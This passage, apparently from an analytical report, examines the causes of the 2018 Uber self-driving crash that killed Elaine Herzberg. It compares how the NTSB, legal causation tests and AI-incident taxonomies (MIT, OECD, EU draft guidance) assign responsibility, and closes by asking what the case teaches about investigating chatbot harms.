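| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at 44 mph |
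| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends. An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
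| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It then treated her as a new object that was standing still or, if it kept classifying her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, travelling along the next lane. It never identified that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

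Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the crash completely, not if it would just make the crash less severe.

### How strong the evidence is for each factor

The evidence against the software is strong, because the car's records show that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and lost her tracking history. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is weaker evidence, because Uber's engineers had by then spent six months learning from the crash.

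Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car in the real crash was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection was meant to work. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down a lot. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem by changing its radars' frequency, so it could have kept the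 factory system on.

Vasquez looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

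Uber had used two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one operator. It told the board that a new tablet had simplified the second person's work and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported in November of that year that Cruise still used two. A second person might not have prevented the crash. Their main task had been to record events on a laptop, so they might have been looking down too. But Vasquez would have found it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

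Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Although it rarely checked the camera recordings, it caught 18 operators between April 2017 and February 2018 and fired nine of them. The board found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a performance award.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives and lawyers a safety warning. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2018 that Miller had complained of frequent damage to the cars and of operators who seemed poorly vetted or trained. The email is good evidence of what Uber had been told, but it does little to show that acting on it would have saved Herzberg. Uber needed nine months after the crash to introduce its reforms, and in five days it could have done little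 more than suspend testing or put a second person back in the cars.

The email also seems inconsistent with Uber's records. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, but the records list only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Both could be right if Miller was counting minor scrapes or damage during manual driving. The board's report does not discuss the warning.

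It also does not discuss pressure to show progress; the evidence for that comes from the press. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, and that staff were preparing to give the new chief executive a smooth demonstration ride. A company that wants smooth rides has a reason to suppress sudden braking, so pressure could have influenced the one-second pause. But Uber said it wanted to avoid false alarms, which is also plausible, and an engineer under no pressure might have made the same choice.

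Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if they tested with an operator on board. Pennsylvania later asked developers who tested above 25 mph to use either a second operator or one with enhanced training. A similar rule in Arizona might have put a second person in the car, although Uber could have chosen the training instead. We can therefore only guess how Arizona's inaction affected this crash.

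Nobody disputes that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk. The nearest one was 380 feet away and signs directed pedestrians to use it, though a brick pattern on the median looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. A blood test found a high level of methamphetamine, and the board thought her behaviour was "possibly" due to drug use. Her crossing was still foreseeable, because Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings.

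### What each body decided

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said Uber was probably not at fault and that the collision would have been hard to avoid "in any kind of mode" (Fortune, 2018). Moir was relying on the car's video, in which Herzberg seems to step out of the shadows. Investigators who visited the road at night found that visibility was much better than the video suggested.

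In November 2019 the NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

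The statement of probable cause does not directly mention the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian. The board covered that in its detailed findings, where it treated errors by experimental software as normal and criticised Uber for not preparing for them. This makes sense as advice to companies that test such cars, but someone who read only the statement would learn more about the operator's phone use than about the driving system.

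The prosecutors' decisions reveal much less about causes. Sheila Sullivan Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Polk may have doubted that Uber caused the death, that it had the state of mind a crime requires, or that the evidence would persuade a jury.

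Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It does not require proof that anyone died as a result, so her conviction did not establish that she caused Herzberg's death.

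The settlement, which Fortune (2019) mentioned in its coverage of Polk's decision that March, did not establish cause either, because companies settle for many reasons, including publicity and legal costs. Of all these outcomes, only the board's findings explain why Herzberg died, and American law would have barred them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

### The same facts under each scheme

Only the NTSB and MIT columns in the table are official. The other columns apply each scheme's published definitions to the evidence above. "Unproven" means the evidence does not show whether the factor made a difference.

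| Factor | NTSB (official) | But-for test | NESS test | MIT causal taxonomy (official) | Goals, Methods and Failures | OECD criterion 3 | EU draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software misjudged her path | Detailed findings | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "AI" | Yes | Failure to act | Yes |
| Pause, and rule against braking to soften a crash | Detailed findings | Only together | Yes, both | – | Poor fit | Failure to act | Unclear, as both worked as designed |
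| Volvo's braking switched off | Detailed findings | Probably | Probably | – | – | Free text | – |
| Operator distracted | Probable cause | Yes | Yes | – | – | Overreliance, human error | Only as a possible exclusion |
| One operator instead of two | Detailed findings | Unproven | Unproven | – | – | Free text | – |
| Employee's warning not heeded | – | Unproven | Unproven | – | – | Free text | – |
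| Pressure to show progress | – | Unproven | Unproven | – | – | Free text | – |
| Weak state oversight | Contributing | Unproven | Unproven | – | – | Free text | – |
| Victim's crossing | Contributing | Yes | Yes | – | – | Free text | – |

The two legal tests mostly agree, because nearly everything that demonstrably went wrong was necessary for Herzberg's death. She would probably have lived if the software had predicted her path, if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Herzberg had used the crosswalk.

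The schemes disagree about the pause and the rule against braking hard to soften a crash. If Uber had removed only the pause, the rule would still have prevented hard braking, because by then the software could not avoid the crash within its limits. If Uber had removed only the rule, the pause would have left 0.2 seconds to brake. Either one alone was enough to keep the car moving at close to full speed, apart from the chance that an earlier alarm would have helped Vasquez. In the launch example, the overruled objection and the concealed test are related in the same way.

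A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing both would have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg from 39 mph to about 30 to 35. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase would have prevented a larger reduction. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s, which most pedestrians survive. Because Uber made all these choices, a court could have considered them together.

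The AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 4* lists the official MIT labels, which a computer assigned, as "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". Naming AI as the main cause contradicts the NTSB, which found that the probable cause was a human failure. An annotator who followed the NTSB would have chosen "human", but the entry would then have left out the software's failure instead of Vasquez's distraction.

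The "post-deployment" label is harder to defend. The AI Incident Database gives MIT's definition of deployment as use by end users "rather than just by developers". Uber's own employee was testing an unfinished system, and the company had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier, so the death happened before deployment by that definition. A researcher who used the labels to find deaths during testing would miss what is probably the best-known case.

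Under Goals, Methods and Failures, the goal is clearly autonomous driving and one of the methods is visual object detection. The closest common label for the technical failure is "generalization failure", since the software could not handle a pedestrian in an unexpected place. That label leaves out the discarded tracking history, but annotators could add a new one, because Pittaras and McGregor designed the taxonomy without a fixed list. Vasquez, the staffing decision and Arizona would still be left out, because the taxonomy covers only technical causes. The pause is a borderline case, since it was a technical feature that worked as Uber intended.

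The OECD form preserves more of the causes. A submitter could select "failure to act" for the software, "overreliance" for Vasquez's trust in it, and "human error" for her use of the phone. The submitter would also have to decide whether the software was a "direct cause" or a "contributing factor". The board's statement supports "contributing factor", while MIT's label supports "direct cause". The remaining factors could go in free text, where they would be hard to count.

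Applying the EU draft is hypothetical, because the crash happened in Arizona and the AI Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate rules. If the guidance did apply, the software's misjudgment would pass its but-for test. Uber might have argued that the death was due to an unexpected error by the person using the system, but that argument would have been weak because Uber had already caught 18 operators with their phones. Uber would have had to report the death within 10 days, but establishing that duty would not have required any mention of staffing, Miller's email or Arizona.

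### Where the numbers run out

The best-documented factors in the death are the pedestrian's crossing, the software's misjudgment and the operator's distraction. If the death required all three, each has the maximum degree of responsibility, 1, because removing any one would have prevented the death. Each factor's Shapley share is then 1/3.

The shares again depend on which factors are listed, though. If we add Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking as a fourth necessary factor, each factor gets 1/4. The software and the braking decision then have a combined share of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the software alone when there were three factors.

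For the move to a single operator, even the degree of responsibility requires a guess:

- If a second person would have stopped Vasquez from watching television, or would have spotted Herzberg in time, the staffing decision gets 1.
- If Vasquez would have put her phone away only with both a second person in the car and regular checks of the recordings, the lack of either was enough to leave her distracted. Each gets 1/2.
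- If she would have kept watching whatever Uber did, and a second person would not have seen Herzberg either, the decision gets 0.

The evidence does not show which of these is right. Miller's warning, the pressure to show progress and Arizona's lack of rules are even harder to quantify, because each could have affected the crash only through several further decisions. Any number assigned to them would mostly reflect the assessor's assumptions about how Uber would have behaved.

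Counting safety culture as a separate cause risks double counting, as with commercial pressure in the launch example, because the board treats the culture as the source of Uber's three other failures. The term is also so broad that it is hard to say what changing only the culture would mean. Uber's later changes, such as adding a second operator and cameras that detect inattention in real time, are much easier to test.

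### Whether a car crash is a useful guide to chatbots

Herzberg's death may be a poor model for harm from chatbots and AI agents. It happened at a known moment, and the car's sensors recorded the preceding seconds in detail. A federal agency, the NTSB, had the expertise to investigate it. Engineers could calculate whether the car would have stopped in time, because braking depends on speed and friction. No such calculation exists for a person who becomes ill or suicidal over months of conversation with a chatbot, and no permanent federal body investigates such cases.

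The databases may also reflect the kinds of incident that researchers studied first. In the AI Incident Database, annotators using Goals, Methods and Failures identified autonomous driving as the known goal in 37 incidents and a chatbot in 18. Labels that work for a car failing to detect an object may not suit a chatbot giving fluent but harmful advice.

This objection is right about the physical part of the case. Nobody should expect an inquiry into a chatbot to produce a table accurate to a tenth of a second, or take its absence as a sign that the chatbot was harmless. Investigators will often have to compare rates of harm across many users, which was not possible with the single death in Tempe.

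It is much less convincing about the organisational part. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a machine's failures when it fails less often. An employee who has approved an AI agent's last thousand actions is in much the same position as Vasquez on her 74th trip. A company that halves the number of people checking the agent's work, or records their work but rarely reviews the recordings, is making the same choices Uber made.

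Even after a 20-month investigation with Uber's cooperation, nobody can say whether heeding the email or keeping the second operator would have saved Herzberg. Investigators of a chatbot death will face the same questions about managers, usually with less access to the company and without an agency like the NTSB to ask them.

If the company has kept the necessary records, chatbot investigators can rerun a conversation thousands of times and measure how often the dangerous answer appears. This gives them an advantage over Uber's engineers, who had only one crash to reproduce.
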